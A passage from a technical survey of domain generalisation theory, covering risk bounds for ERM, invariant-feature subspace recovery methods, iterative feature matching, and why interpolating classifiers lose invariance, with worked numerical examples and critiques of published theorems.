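The terms with nE are the usual error from finite data. The other two are as large as they would be if the training set had only E examples, and more samples per environment don't reduce them. With δ = 0.05 and five environments, the last term alone is 1.8, although no loss exceeds 1. Getting it below 0.1 takes about 1,660 environments.

For typical classes, ERM's average risk approaches the best in the class at a rate of 1/√(nE) + 1/√E. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming a method beats ERM in theory should either show that it converges faster, if only by a constant factor, or justify extrapolation with assumptions about how the data are generated. They also recommend regularising more strongly for new environments than for familiar ones, and tuning the regularisation on whole held-out environments, since held-out examples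 from known environments give an optimistic estimate of risk in new ones. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) add lower bounds that apply to any learning method, to find out how much it is possible to improve on ERM.

A predictor with an average error of 0.25 across environments could make no errors in three quarters of them and nothing but errors in the rest. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − κ, the risk in a new environment is at most the average plus √((1 − κ)/κ) standard deviations, which is 4.4 standard deviations for κ = 0.05. Having the same risk in every environment would help, because the standard deviation would then be zero, but IRM's invariance constraint doesn't guarantee this. In the example with two competing invariant predictors, the risk of 0.3X₂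 varied between environments.

### Bounds that include the target

All of these guarantees require the new environment to come from 𝒟. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2023), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, note that learning is impossible if the target is arbitrary or drastically different from the sources. Some bounds appear to avoid this limit by including a term for the distance between the training environments and the target.

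Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, gives a bound of this type. For losses between 0 and M, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ the average risk over the target environments is at most the training loss plus

β√(log(1/δ)/(2nE)) + 2√2 · M · J.

J is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the target and training environments. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. β is the most a predictor's average training loss can change when one environment's data are replaced.

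The learner can't calculate J without target data, as Zheng acknowledges. In the Gaussian example, a learner trained only at θ = 1 returns μ_c + μ_s, whose error is 1.3% if the target also has θ = 1 and 91% if it has θ = −1. Any certificate computed from the training data alone is the same for both targets, so it would have to allow for an error of 91% to hold for both. A bound containing J can also hold for both, but we can't use it to determine which target we have.

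Even if we knew J, the bound would often be useless, because its second term exceeds M once J is above 0.354. J also counts changes in inputs that the predictor ignores. Between θ = 1 and θ = −1, the second term is more than 2M, although μ_c has the same error in both. An intermediate step in the proof uses a sharper version of this term that compares only predictions and labels. That version would be zero for μ_c, but it still depends on the unknown target.

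The first term is also wrong. It comes from Zheng's Theorem 2, which says that the average training loss of a β-stable predictor exceeds its expectation by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nEε²/β²). The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of independent data strays from its expectation, given how much each piece of data can change it. Zheng multiplies the deviation ε by nE, as if the function were the sum of the losses, but keeps the β that belongs to their average. Applied consistently to E blocks of data, the inequality gives

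exp(−2ε²/(Eβ²)).

A counterexample with coin flips shows that the printed theorem is false. Suppose there are 100 environments with one example each, and each loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one environment changes the average loss by at most 0.01, so β = 0.01. The probability that the average is at least 0.55 is about 18%, but under the printed theorem it would be below e^(−5000). The corrected bound is 61%.

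Zheng also applies the theorem to a predictor chosen using the data, although the theorem only covers predictors fixed beforehand. For example, a predictor that memorises 100 random labels has zero training loss but is still wrong half the time on new ones. The paper's proof of its guarantee for regularised learning from small samples relies on this theorem, so it doesn't establish the guarantee.

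In a companion paper, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a minimum number of samples per environment of the form A/E + B, where E is the number of environments. Adding environments would reduce A/E but not B. The proof assumes that one predictor trained on the pooled data fits at least as well, on average, as separate predictors trained on each environment, when in fact the separate predictors fit at least as well as the pooled one. For example, if half the environments reverse the labels of the other half, separate predictors can be perfect while any single predictor is wrong half the time.

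Whether each environment needs a minimum number of samples depends on the goal. In Li and colleagues' bound on average risk, every term shrinks as E grows, even with n = 1, because one example from each of many random environments is an ordinary sample from their mixture. Dwork and colleagues' method does need a minimum, because it has to estimate each environment's error separately.

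## Can unstable features be projected out before the classifier is trained?

IRM learns a representation and a classifier together. Linear models allow a more direct approach, in which the learner finds the directions in which the data differ between environments, removes them, and then trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

### Removing the directions in which class means vary

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two methods of this kind, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov. They use Rosenfeld and colleagues' Gaussian model with linear mixing. The learner sees x = Az_c + Bz_s, where the matrices A and B together form an invertible d×d matrix. In environment e, the examples with label +1 have mean

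Aμ_c + Bμ_e.

The first term is the same in every environment, so any difference between the means comes from the spurious features. ISR-Mean has four steps:

1. Average the inputs with label +1 in each environment.
2. Subtract the overall average from these E means and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary and measures the variation along each by an eigenvalue.
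3. Keep the d_c directions with the smallest eigenvalues.
4. Project all the training data onto those directions and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

With unlimited data, a direction p has eigenvalue zero exactly when p·B(μ_e − μ_e′) = 0 for every pair of environments. If the differences between the spurious means span all d_s dimensions, this forces p·x to depend on z_c alone. The d_c kept directions together preserve all of z_c, because the mixing is invertible. Since E means have at most E − 1 independent differences, E must be at least d_s + 1. Wang, Si and colleagues prove that ISR-Mean then returns the optimal invariant predictor. (Their stated condition, that no spurious mean is an affine combination of the others, can't hold for more than d_s + 1 environments, but the proof only needs the differences to span.)

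Linear IRM has nearly the same environment complexity, but it also needs conditions on the variances. In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature, the combination 1.618·z_c + z_s satisfied IRM's constraint in both environments. The class means in the two environments are (1, 2) and (1, 3), which differ only in the second coordinate, so ISR-Mean removes the spurious feature. ISR-Mean also avoids IRM's optimisation difficulties, since the eigenvectors are easy to compute and fitting a linear classifier with logistic loss is a convex problem.

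With too few environments, ISR-Mean fails in the same way as IRM. In the earlier example with spurious means (2, 1) and (1, 2), IRM relied on the sum of the two features. ISR-Mean removes their difference and keeps the sum, so it learns the same classifier.

### Using covariances instead

ISR-Cov compares the spread of the data. In this model, the covariance of the inputs with label +1 is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ. Subtracting the covariances of two environments leaves

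(σ_1² − σ_2²)BBᵀ,

which has exactly d_s nonzero eigenvalues if the two variances differ. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero again span the directions that depend only on z_c. Two environments, the fewest that any method could use, are therefore enough for any d_s, and the spurious means don't matter.

ISR-Cov relies on the core features having the same covariance in every environment. If one hospital's scanner added noise to the core features, ISR-Cov would treat them as unstable. It also fails when the spurious features have the same variance in every environment, as they do in one of the standard synthetic tests.

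Wang, Si and colleagues ran both methods on synthetic data with five core and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment. ISR-Mean matched a classifier trained without useful spurious features once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two environments if the variances differed.

### Several classes, and regression

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam et al., 2023) extends ISR-Mean to k classes. With E environments, each class contributes up to E − 1 directions of variation, so k classes can reveal up to k(E − 1). The number of environments needed for d_s spurious dimensions therefore falls to ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1. With ten classes and 100 spurious dimensions, the method needs 11 environments instead of 101.

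Having more classes reduces the number of environments needed only if the spurious means of different classes vary in different directions. In the two-class Gaussian model, the class means are negatives of each other, so the second class adds no new direction. The theorem's printed condition doesn't exclude this case, because it requires only that the spurious means span enough dimensions. Suppose one class has spurious means (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two environments, and the other class has their negatives. These means span the plane, so the theorem would guarantee success with two environments. But within each class the means differ only along (1, −1), so the method finds one spurious direction instead of two. The condition has to apply to the differences within classes.

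Regression has no classes to condition on, so ISR-Regression uses the mean of all inputs in each environment. It needs d_s + 1 environments, and the core features must have the same mean in all of them. If age were a core feature and patients in one hospital were older, the method would remove age.

The regression model is also unusually easy because the label is a noiseless linear function of the core features. The spurious features are z_s = W_e z_c + b_e, where W_e and b_e vary by environment. Pooled least squares can therefore reach zero error using the core features alone. If W_1 − W_2 has rank d_s, no predictor that uses the spurious features has zero error in both environments, so ERM with unlimited data and exact optimisation finds the invariant predictor from two environments. ISR-Regression beat ERM in the synthetic experiments, but Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues had made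 the spurious features 50 times larger, which makes the core features harder to learn under regularisation.

### How sampling noise changes the recovered subspace

The theorems for all four methods assume unlimited data in each environment. With finite data, the estimated class means also vary slightly along the core directions. The following calculation illustrates the effect on ISR-Mean and is not one of the published ISR theorems.

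Suppose a core feature z_c and a spurious feature z_s both have variance 1, and the true class means in three environments are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). The covariance matrix of these means has eigenvalues 0 and 0.667, and the eigenvector for 0 points along z_c. If each class mean is estimated from 100 examples, a typical error is 0.1, and the estimates might be (1.1, 1), (0.9, 2) and (1, 3). The eigenvalues then become 0.005 and 0.668, and the direction that ISR-Mean keeps shifts from z_c to approximately z_c + 0.05·z_s. A classifier using z_c alone would have an error of 16% whether the spurious mean is 3 or −3, but the ISR-Mean classifier has an error of 12.5% at 3 and 19.8% at −3.

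The small positive eigenvalue shows that the estimates are noisy, but it appears only because there are more than d_s + 1 environments. With exactly d_s + 1, the centred means span at most d_s dimensions, so the other eigenvalues are zero however noisy the estimates are. The recovered directions would still be wrong, but the eigenvalues would not show it.

A standard result from matrix theory, the Davis–Kahan theorem, bounds this kind of rotation. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that depends only on the eigenvalues of the true matrix. Let C be the true covariance matrix of the class means, Ĉ its estimate, and γ the smallest positive eigenvalue of C, which is the gap separating spurious directions from core ones. With one spurious dimension, the angle φ between the true and estimated spurious directions satisfies

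sin φ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖/γ,

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. In the example, ‖Ĉ − C‖ is 0.037, so the bound is 0.11. The actual value is 0.05.

To see how the sample size enters, suppose the input has noise of variance σ² in each of d directions. With n examples per environment and balanced labels, each class mean averages n/2 of them, so every coordinate has an error of variance 2σ²/n. For Gaussian noise, ‖Ĉ − C‖ is then typically at most about

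2s√λ + s², with s = σ√(2/n) · (1 + √(d/E)),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of C. With one spurious dimension, λ = γ and the bound on sin φ becomes 4s/√γ + 2s²/γ. For large d, keeping it fixed requires n to grow in proportion to d/γ.

The next table keeps the three environments and σ = 1 but adds 98 coordinates of pure noise, so d = 100. The middle column uses the approximation tan φ ≈ σ√(2d/(nEγ)).

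| Samples per environment | Typical sin φ | Bound on sin φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | above 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With 1,000 samples, about 30% of the spurious signal's length remains after the projection. The average spurious mean is 2, so about 0.6 remains, compared with a core signal of 1. The bound is uninformative at this sample size because it is at least 1, and a sine can't exceed 1.

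With several spurious dimensions, γ depends on the direction in which the environments differ least, and the bound gains a factor of √d_s. In the earlier example with spurious means (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1), the positive eigenvalues are 1.69 and 0.09. Three environments are enough in principle to identify both spurious directions, but the direction with the smaller eigenvalue becomes hard to estimate at much lower noise than the other.

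ISR-Cov has the same problem when the variances are close. With ten input dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment, noise alone produces eigenvalues of about 0.13 in the difference of two covariance matrices with variances near 1. If the spurious variances were 1 and 1.05, the spurious features would produce eigenvalues of only 0.05. Wang, Si and colleagues warn about this case and propose a more robust version, which they used in their experiments. It repeats the procedure for many pairs of environments and averages the resulting subspaces.

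### Results on features from trained networks

Real images don't follow the linear model, so Wang, Si and colleagues applied ISR to the features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. They used three datasets: Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird; CelebA, where gender correlates with hair colour; and MultiNLI, where negation words correlate with the label "contradiction". The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of label and spurious attribute with the lowest accuracy. GroupDRO is a training method that directly minimises the worst group's loss.

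| Dataset and training | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

ISR improves on ERM by a large margin, but ERM followed by ISR still performs worse than GroupDRO alone. ISR-Mean slightly lowered GroupDRO's result on Waterbirds, although the paper's text describes an improvement in every case. ISR-Cov's gain on CelebA came with a fall in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

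These experiments are easier than the hospital problem in one respect, because the environment labels directly identify what to remove. Each environment consists of all the examples with one value of the spurious attribute, such as a water background. Wang, Si and colleagues found that 10% of these labels were enough for ISR-Mean to reach 73.4% on Waterbirds.

The theorems explain little of the improvement. With two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one direction, so Wang, Si and colleagues assumed a single spurious dimension (d_s = 1). For ISR-Cov they tuned d_s. They also sometimes shrank the spurious directions instead of deleting them. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, while the network's features have 2,048 dimensions, so a class mean for that group would be very noisy.

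Both extensions improved on the baselines but fell well short of models trained on data without the spurious correlation. On a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, the multi-class method raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.2% to 78.5% and IRM's from 73.9% to 82.0%, while a model trained without the colour correlation reached 99%. For predicting how far an image of clothing had been rotated, ISR-Regression lowered ERM's root mean squared error from 0.262 to 0.247, while a model trained without the spurious correlation had an error of 0.112.

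### Iterative Feature Matching

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) removes spurious features in several rounds. The algorithm divides the training environments into separate groups and uses one group per round. In each round, it looks for the largest projection of the remaining features whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment in the group. It stops when only d_c dimensions remain, then trains a classifier on them by ERM. The stopping rule requires knowing d_c.

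Choosing the largest projection keeps the core features, because they match in every environment and leaving them out would only make the projection smaller. Some spurious directions may also match by coincidence. Suppose two independent spurious features have variances 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in another. Their sum has variance 3 in both, so it can remain after the first round. If the next group contains environments where the sum has variances 5 and 2, the second round removes it.

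This takes few environments because each one imposes many equations. Choosing k out of d_s spurious dimensions leaves k(d_s − k) free parameters, and each additional environment imposes about k²/2 equations. For k = d_s/2, there are k² free parameters, so about two additional environments are enough to rule out a match. A small group of environments can therefore halve the number of spurious dimensions, and ten halvings reduce 1,000 dimensions to about one.

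Searching for a projection that matches in all environments at once would take many more environments. A single direction among 1,000 spurious dimensions has 999 free parameters, and each additional environment imposes only one equation, so the search could find a direction that happens to match in hundreds of environments. With separate groups, the algorithm must choose its first-round directions without data from the later environments. Once two spurious dimensions remain, a direction has only one free parameter, and three new environments are enough to remove both dimensions. Reusing the first group wouldn't help, because whatever survived the first round already matches there.

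The guarantee depends on the environments being random in a particular way. Chen and colleagues assume that the spurious covariance in environment e is

Σ̄_e + G_eG_eᵀ,

where Σ̄_e is fixed and may be chosen adversarially, and G_e is a d_s×d_s matrix of independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh for each environment. Every spurious direction therefore changes at random between environments. If some spurious features had the same covariance everywhere, matching covariances could not remove them.

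Under this assumption, Iterative Feature Matching finds the optimal invariant predictor in O(log d_s) rounds with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(d_s)). The probability is over the random covariances, since each environment supplies unlimited data. In the proof, the later rounds each need on the order of log d_s environments, so the total is of order (log d_s)², which is still far below d_s when d_s is large. Chen and colleagues summarise the total as O(log d_s), but this treats the number per round as constant, and their notation hides logarithmic factors.

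### Why ERM and IRM still fail in this model

The random covariances might have made the problem easier for every method, so Chen and colleagues also prove lower bounds for ERM and IRM when E ≤ d_s.

For ERM, let σ be the smaller of the core noise level and the fixed part of the spurious noise level, and let w = (w_c, w_s) be a unit-length linear classifier. If its accuracy in a training environment is at least 1 − Q(2|μ_c|/σ), then w_c·μ_c + w_s·μ_e is at least 2|μ_c|, so w_s·μ_e is at least as large as w_c·μ_c. If the spurious mean then changes sign, this sum becomes zero or negative, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time. With |μ_c| = 0.1 and σ = 1, this applies to any classifier more than 58% accurate in every training environment. The theorem assumes that ERM's solution is this accurate, which is plausible when there are many more spurious features than core ones.

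For IRM, the relevant question is whether some spurious direction u satisfies

uᵀΣ_e u = u·μ_e for every training environment e,

where Σ_e is the spurious covariance. This is Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for a misleadingly stable direction, with a full covariance matrix in place of a single variance. With d_s = 2 and two environments, each equation describes an ellipse through the origin. If the two spurious means are linearly independent, the ellipses cross at the origin, so they must also cross somewhere else, and that second point is the direction u. Chen and colleagues use differential topology to extend this argument to d_s ellipsoids in d_s dimensions. IRM may then prefer u to the core features if it predicts the training labels better.

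An appendix to the same paper improves on logarithmic growth under this assumption, with a method that needs only two environments. It subtracts their covariances, as ISR-Cov does, and the random difference reveals the whole spurious subspace. Chen and colleagues call this method "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on the data model. Their main aim was to explain why feature matching works in neural networks, for example in CORAL, which trains a classifier while pushing the means and covariances of its features to agree across environments.

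With finite samples, estimated covariances almost never match exactly, so the experiments minimise a penalty on the mismatch instead. On Gaussian data with three core and 32 spurious dimensions and 1,000 samples per environment, Iterative Feature Matching was more accurate than ERM, IRM and CORAL.

Chen and colleagues tested CORAL matching at several layers of a neural network. They added a row of noise pixels to handwritten digits, whose mean depended on the digit in training but not in testing. A three-layer network reached 56.0% test accuracy with ERM, 65.2% with matching at the last layer, and 75.5% with matching at every layer using a separate group of environments for each. Using all the environments at every layer gave 77.9%, so the separation that the proof relies on did not help here. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each method by test accuracy, which biases all these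 figures upward.

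## Why do models that fit their training data perfectly lose invariance?

Many neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. Models that fit their training data this closely often still do well on new data, although classical theory suggests they should do badly. This is called benign overfitting, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) lists proofs of it for linear regression, kernel methods and linear classifiers.

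In a linear model with many dimensions, overfitting can be benign because the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A classifier can fit a difficult example, in effect memorising it, by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights. This barely changes its predictions on other examples.

Benign overfitting concerns new data from the training distribution. When the environment changes, fitting the training set perfectly can do real damage.

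### Larger models and small groups

In an early study, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on the CelebA hair-colour task. They weighted the examples so that each combination of label and gender counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The networks wide enough to fit all the training examples had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model that fit all the training examples.

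Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose that 10% of 3,000 training examples go against the spurious correlation, and that a noisy core feature gets 16% of them wrong. A model relying on the spurious feature has to memorise 300 examples, while one relying on the core feature has to memorise 480. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, and training tends to produce small ones, so it favours the spurious feature. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that fit every example with a margin of at least 1. Upweighting the rare groups doesn't help, because training converges to the same classifier whatever the weighting.

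Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for data with one core feature, one spurious feature and many pure noise features. The max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 when there are enough noise features, whereas the reweighted classifier's worst-group error can be below 1/4 when there are none. The theorem requires a nearly noiseless spurious feature and at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one.

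In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced. Discarding majority examples from CelebA until the groups were equal in size left only 3.4% of the data, but a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models generally did not hurt worst-group performance under ERM, which gives no group extra weight. Making pretrained models larger improved it on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that ERM had a high worst-group error at every model size and that large models lost the benefit small ones got from reweighting.

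### An impossibility theorem for interpolating classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers only the max-margin classifier, so another classifier might fit the data perfectly and still ignore the spurious feature. Wald and colleagues show that in some problems, no classifier that fits the data with more than a given margin can ignore the spurious feature.

They use the two-environment Gaussian model, with N₁ and N₂ examples and N = N₁ + N₂. Write r_c and r_s for the lengths of the core signal μ_c and the spurious signal μ_s. A classifier w separates the training data with normalised margin γ if

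y_i(w·x_i)/|w| > γσ√d for every training example i.

Since σ√d is roughly the length of the noise in one input, γ measures distance from the decision boundary as a fraction of that length.

Take any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any γ between 0 and 1/(4√N), any target error ε > 0, θ₁ = 1, and any θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). Then there are values of r_c, r_s, σ and d > N for which each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

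- **Invariance is attainable.** A two-stage method finds a classifier with robust error below ε.
- **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of y·x over all the training examples separates them with normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
- **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If μ_c and μ_s point in random perpendicular directions, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with normalised margin γ has robust error at least ½.

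Invariant interpolating classifiers can exist in the theorem's setting. When ε is below 1/(100N), μ_c classifies all N training examples correctly with probability above 99%. Adding the average noise vector to μ_c gives a nearly invariant classifier with a margin of about 1/(4√N). Wald and colleagues also produced an invariant interpolator in a simulation by subtracting the spurious signal from every input before training. A learner can't do this without knowing μ_s, and the theorem shows that the training data don't contain enough information to pick out the invariant interpolator from the others, however much computing power the learner has.

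The failure also applies to other definitions of invariance. In this model, a classifier must have w·μ_s = 0 to be calibrated in every environment, to have equal error rates across environments, or to have the same output distribution given the label in every environment.

### Why a margin brings in the spurious signal

If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c and both are positive, the robust error is at least ½, because the two signals cancel at θ = −(w·μ_c)/(w·μ_s) and the classifier does no better than chance. If w·μ_c is zero or negative, the error is at least ½ at θ = 0. The proof therefore has to show that the ratio of w·μ_s to w·μ_c is at least 1 whenever w·μ_c is positive.

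Let σ² = 1/d, so that each noise vector has length about 1, and scale w to length 1. Any classifier can be written as

w = Σ_i β_i y_i x_i + w_⊥,

where w_⊥ is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

The part of w outside the span of the data, w_⊥, hardly matters, because its inner products with μ_c and μ_s are negligible when d is large enough. The signals point in random directions, so the learner can't infer from the data where μ_c points in the d − N dimensions the data don't cover. Any w_⊥ it chooses is therefore almost perpendicular to μ_c, and their inner product is at most of order r_c/√(d − N). The same argument applies to μ_s.

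Inside the span, let B₁ and B₂ be the sums of the β_i over the two environments. Since the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the margin of example i in environment e is about

β_i + r_c²(B₁ + B₂) + θ_e r_s²(B₁ + θ₂B₂).

The first term comes from memorising the example, and the other two come from the signals that all examples share. Every margin must exceed γ, so the margins in the first environment add up to more than N₁γ. The theorem assumes both signals are so weak (r_s² is at most about 1/(64N)) that most of this total must come from B₁. Wald and colleagues make the argument precise with Lagrange duality and find that B₁ + θ₂B₂ is at least N₁γ/4. The lower bound on θ₂ stops the second environment from cancelling the first.

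The two alignments are then approximately

w·μ_s ≈ r_s²(B₁ + θ₂B₂) and w·μ_c ≈ r_c²(B₁ + B₂).

Each input from the first environment contains both signals, so using it to memorise an example adds μ_s to the weights as well as μ_c. If θ₂ = 0, inputs from the second environment add μ_c alone. But w has length 1, which limits B₂ to about √(2N₂). Combining these bounds gives

(w·μ_c)/(w·μ_s) ≤ (r_c²/r_s²) · (3 + √(512N₂)/(N₁γ)).

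If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the core signal, the right-hand side is below 1 and the classifier fails.

### The conditions in numbers

The theorem's condition on the signals is

r_s²/r_c² ≥ C · (1 + √N₂/(N₁γ)),

where C is a constant. With N₁ = 800 and N₂ = 100, the largest margin the theorem covers is γ = 1/120. N₁γ is then 6.7, so θ₂ must exceed about −0.04 and r_s²/r_c² must be at least 2.5C. The table adds a smaller margin and a case with equal environments.

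| N₁, N₂ | γ | θ₂ must exceed | r_s²/r_c² must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800, 100 | 1/120 | −0.04 | 2.5C |
| 800, 100 | 1/1,200 | −0.004 | 16C |
| 450, 450 | 1/120 | −0.01 | 6.7C |

The proof uses C = 32, which gives a ratio of 80 in the first row. The inequality above gives the same conclusion once the ratio reaches about 37, where the spurious signal is six times as long as the core signal. The proof's other constants are much more restrictive and require a dimension in the trillions. So the theorem establishes that such problems exist, but we can't use its constants to predict the size at which a practical model would start to fail.

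The high dimension also explains how the core signal can be both weak and useful. The signal is tiny compared with a whole noise vector, which makes it hard to find. But the noise in any single direction is only 1/√d, so a learner that knew the direction of μ_c would make almost no errors.

### A simulation with five invariance methods

Wald and colleagues tested how existing methods behave as the dimension grows. They used 800 examples with θ₁ = 1 and 100 with θ₂ = 0, set r_c = 1 and r_s = 2, and adjusted the noise so that overfitting would stay benign within a distribution. They trained linear models with ERM, with their two-stage method and with five methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. The five were IRMv1, CORAL, GroupDRO, VREx (which penalises differences in risk between environments) and MMD (which matches the distribution of features across environments). They repeated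 the experiment with 15 random seeds.

In low dimensions, the five methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Above roughly 100 dimensions, the models began to fit the training set perfectly, and the advantage shrank as the dimension rose. IRMv1 ended up almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method didn't fit the training set perfectly, and it learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

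The ratio r_s²/r_c² was 4 here, below the 37 that the proof requires for these sample sizes at γ = 1/120. Failure therefore seems to be more common than the theorem guarantees, at least for these methods.

### IRMv1 favours large margins

The earlier analysis of IRMv1 showed that its estimated penalty is zero under squared loss for any model that fits every label exactly. Under logistic loss the penalty never reaches zero, so it could in principle still distinguish between interpolating classifiers, but Wald and colleagues prove that it does so incorrectly.

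Suppose two classifiers separate the training data with smallest margins of 1 and 1.1. If we multiply their weights by 100, the logistic loss on the closest example is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the first and e⁻¹¹⁰ for the second, which is about 22,000 times smaller. The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is an average of margins multiplied by derivatives of the loss, so it shrinks in much the same way. The classifier with the larger margin therefore has both a lower loss and a lower penalty.

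The formal result is for the IRMv1 objective with a small added penalty on |w|². If the pooled data are linearly separable, then as the penalty goes to zero, the direction of the solution can converge only to a max-margin classifier for those data, which doesn't depend on which environment each example came from.

This result describes the minimisers of the objective. It doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches them, because the IRMv1 penalty isn't convex. In the simulation, though, IRMv1 without the extra penalty found a classifier very close to the max-margin one, as did VREx. CORAL and MMD didn't maximise the margin, but they still separated the data by a clear margin, and they failed as the dimension grew.

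### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out invariance only for interpolating classifiers with a large enough margin, though it is often summarised as covering all of them. Suppose θ₂ = 0 and a learner averages y·x over the second environment alone. The resulting classifier contains μ_c and noise but no μ_s. If d grows while the sample sizes and signal lengths stay fixed, its robust error goes to zero and it classifies every training example correctly. The theorem does not apply to this classifier because its normalised margin on the first environment is only about r_c²√N₂, which is less than γ/2,000 with the proof's constants.

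The proof by Wald and colleagues rules out invariance only at margins that are large compared with what the core signal can supply. Standard training usually aims for such a margin, so the result is relevant to it. Wald and colleagues believe the theorem essentially rules out consistent invariance for any interpolating rule, because the margin γ can be as small as we like. But the signal strengths in the theorem depend on γ, so no single problem in it defeats every positive margin.

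The limit on θ₂ also matters. With equal amounts of data from θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, the spurious signal cancels in the average of y·x, as in an earlier example. If σ² = 1/d and d is large enough, this average separates the training set with normalised margin above 1/(4√N), and its robust error is close to zero. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models stop hurting the worst group when the groups are balanced. For the theorem to hold at every θ₂ from −1 to 1, the first environment must be more than 4,600 times as large as the second.

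The theorem also relies on the signals having random directions. If μ_c were fixed in advance, a rule could return it without looking at the data. So the theorem doesn't cover a learner with good prior information about which directions carry the core signal, perhaps from pretraining on other data.

The theorem also covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones, because they think any reasonable method should at least succeed in the linear case. Neural networks can also pick up spurious features without interpolating. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer networks trained online on a problem where the spurious feature is linear and the true signal is quadratic. It proves that an easier spurious feature slows down the learning of the signal. In its experiments, the networks kept the spurious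 feature even after they had learned the signal.

### When more parameters help under distribution shift

Other work finds that overparameterisation improves performance under distribution shift. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies regression on random ReLU features. It assumes a covariate shift in which the inputs change from x to x + δ, with δ independent of x. For example, a model trained to predict men's weight from their height in one country might be used in another where men are taller.

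In this setting, a model's excess error can vanish on the training distribution but stay constant after the shift. The extra error comes from memorised noise, which has a larger effect on shifted inputs. Adding parameters reduces this error by making the memorised directions closer to perpendicular. Averaging several independently trained models has a similar effect.

In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also assume covariate shift. They prove that overfitting can remain benign for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights) if the covariance of the target inputs has a suitable structure.

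Neither result conflicts with Wald and colleagues' theorem, because covariate shift leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged, while in the Gaussian model that prediction changes with θ.

A third line of work concerns stability under small changes to the input. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It shows that, for noisy data, an interpolating classifier with about N parameters must be unstable, and that high stability requires on the order of N·d parameters.

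A stable classifier can still rely on a spurious feature. In the earlier Gaussian example with |μ_c| = 1, |μ_s| = 2 and σ = 1, the average distance to the boundary at θ = 1 is 2.2 for the classifier μ_c + μ_s and 1.2 for μ_c. The larger distance makes μ_c + μ_s more stable, even though it fails when the background reverses.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a case where the label depends only on the core features, but these are correlated with spurious ones. The paper measures reliance on the spurious features by replacing the core features with unrelated ones and checking whether the prediction still correlates with the original label. Ordinary least squares with more samples than input features shows no such reliance on average, but adding a ridge penalty introduces some.

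They then prove that a random-feature model with p parameters, where p is much larger than N, makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with penalty

(μ̃²/μ₁²) · (d/N) + (d/(μ₁²p)) · λ.

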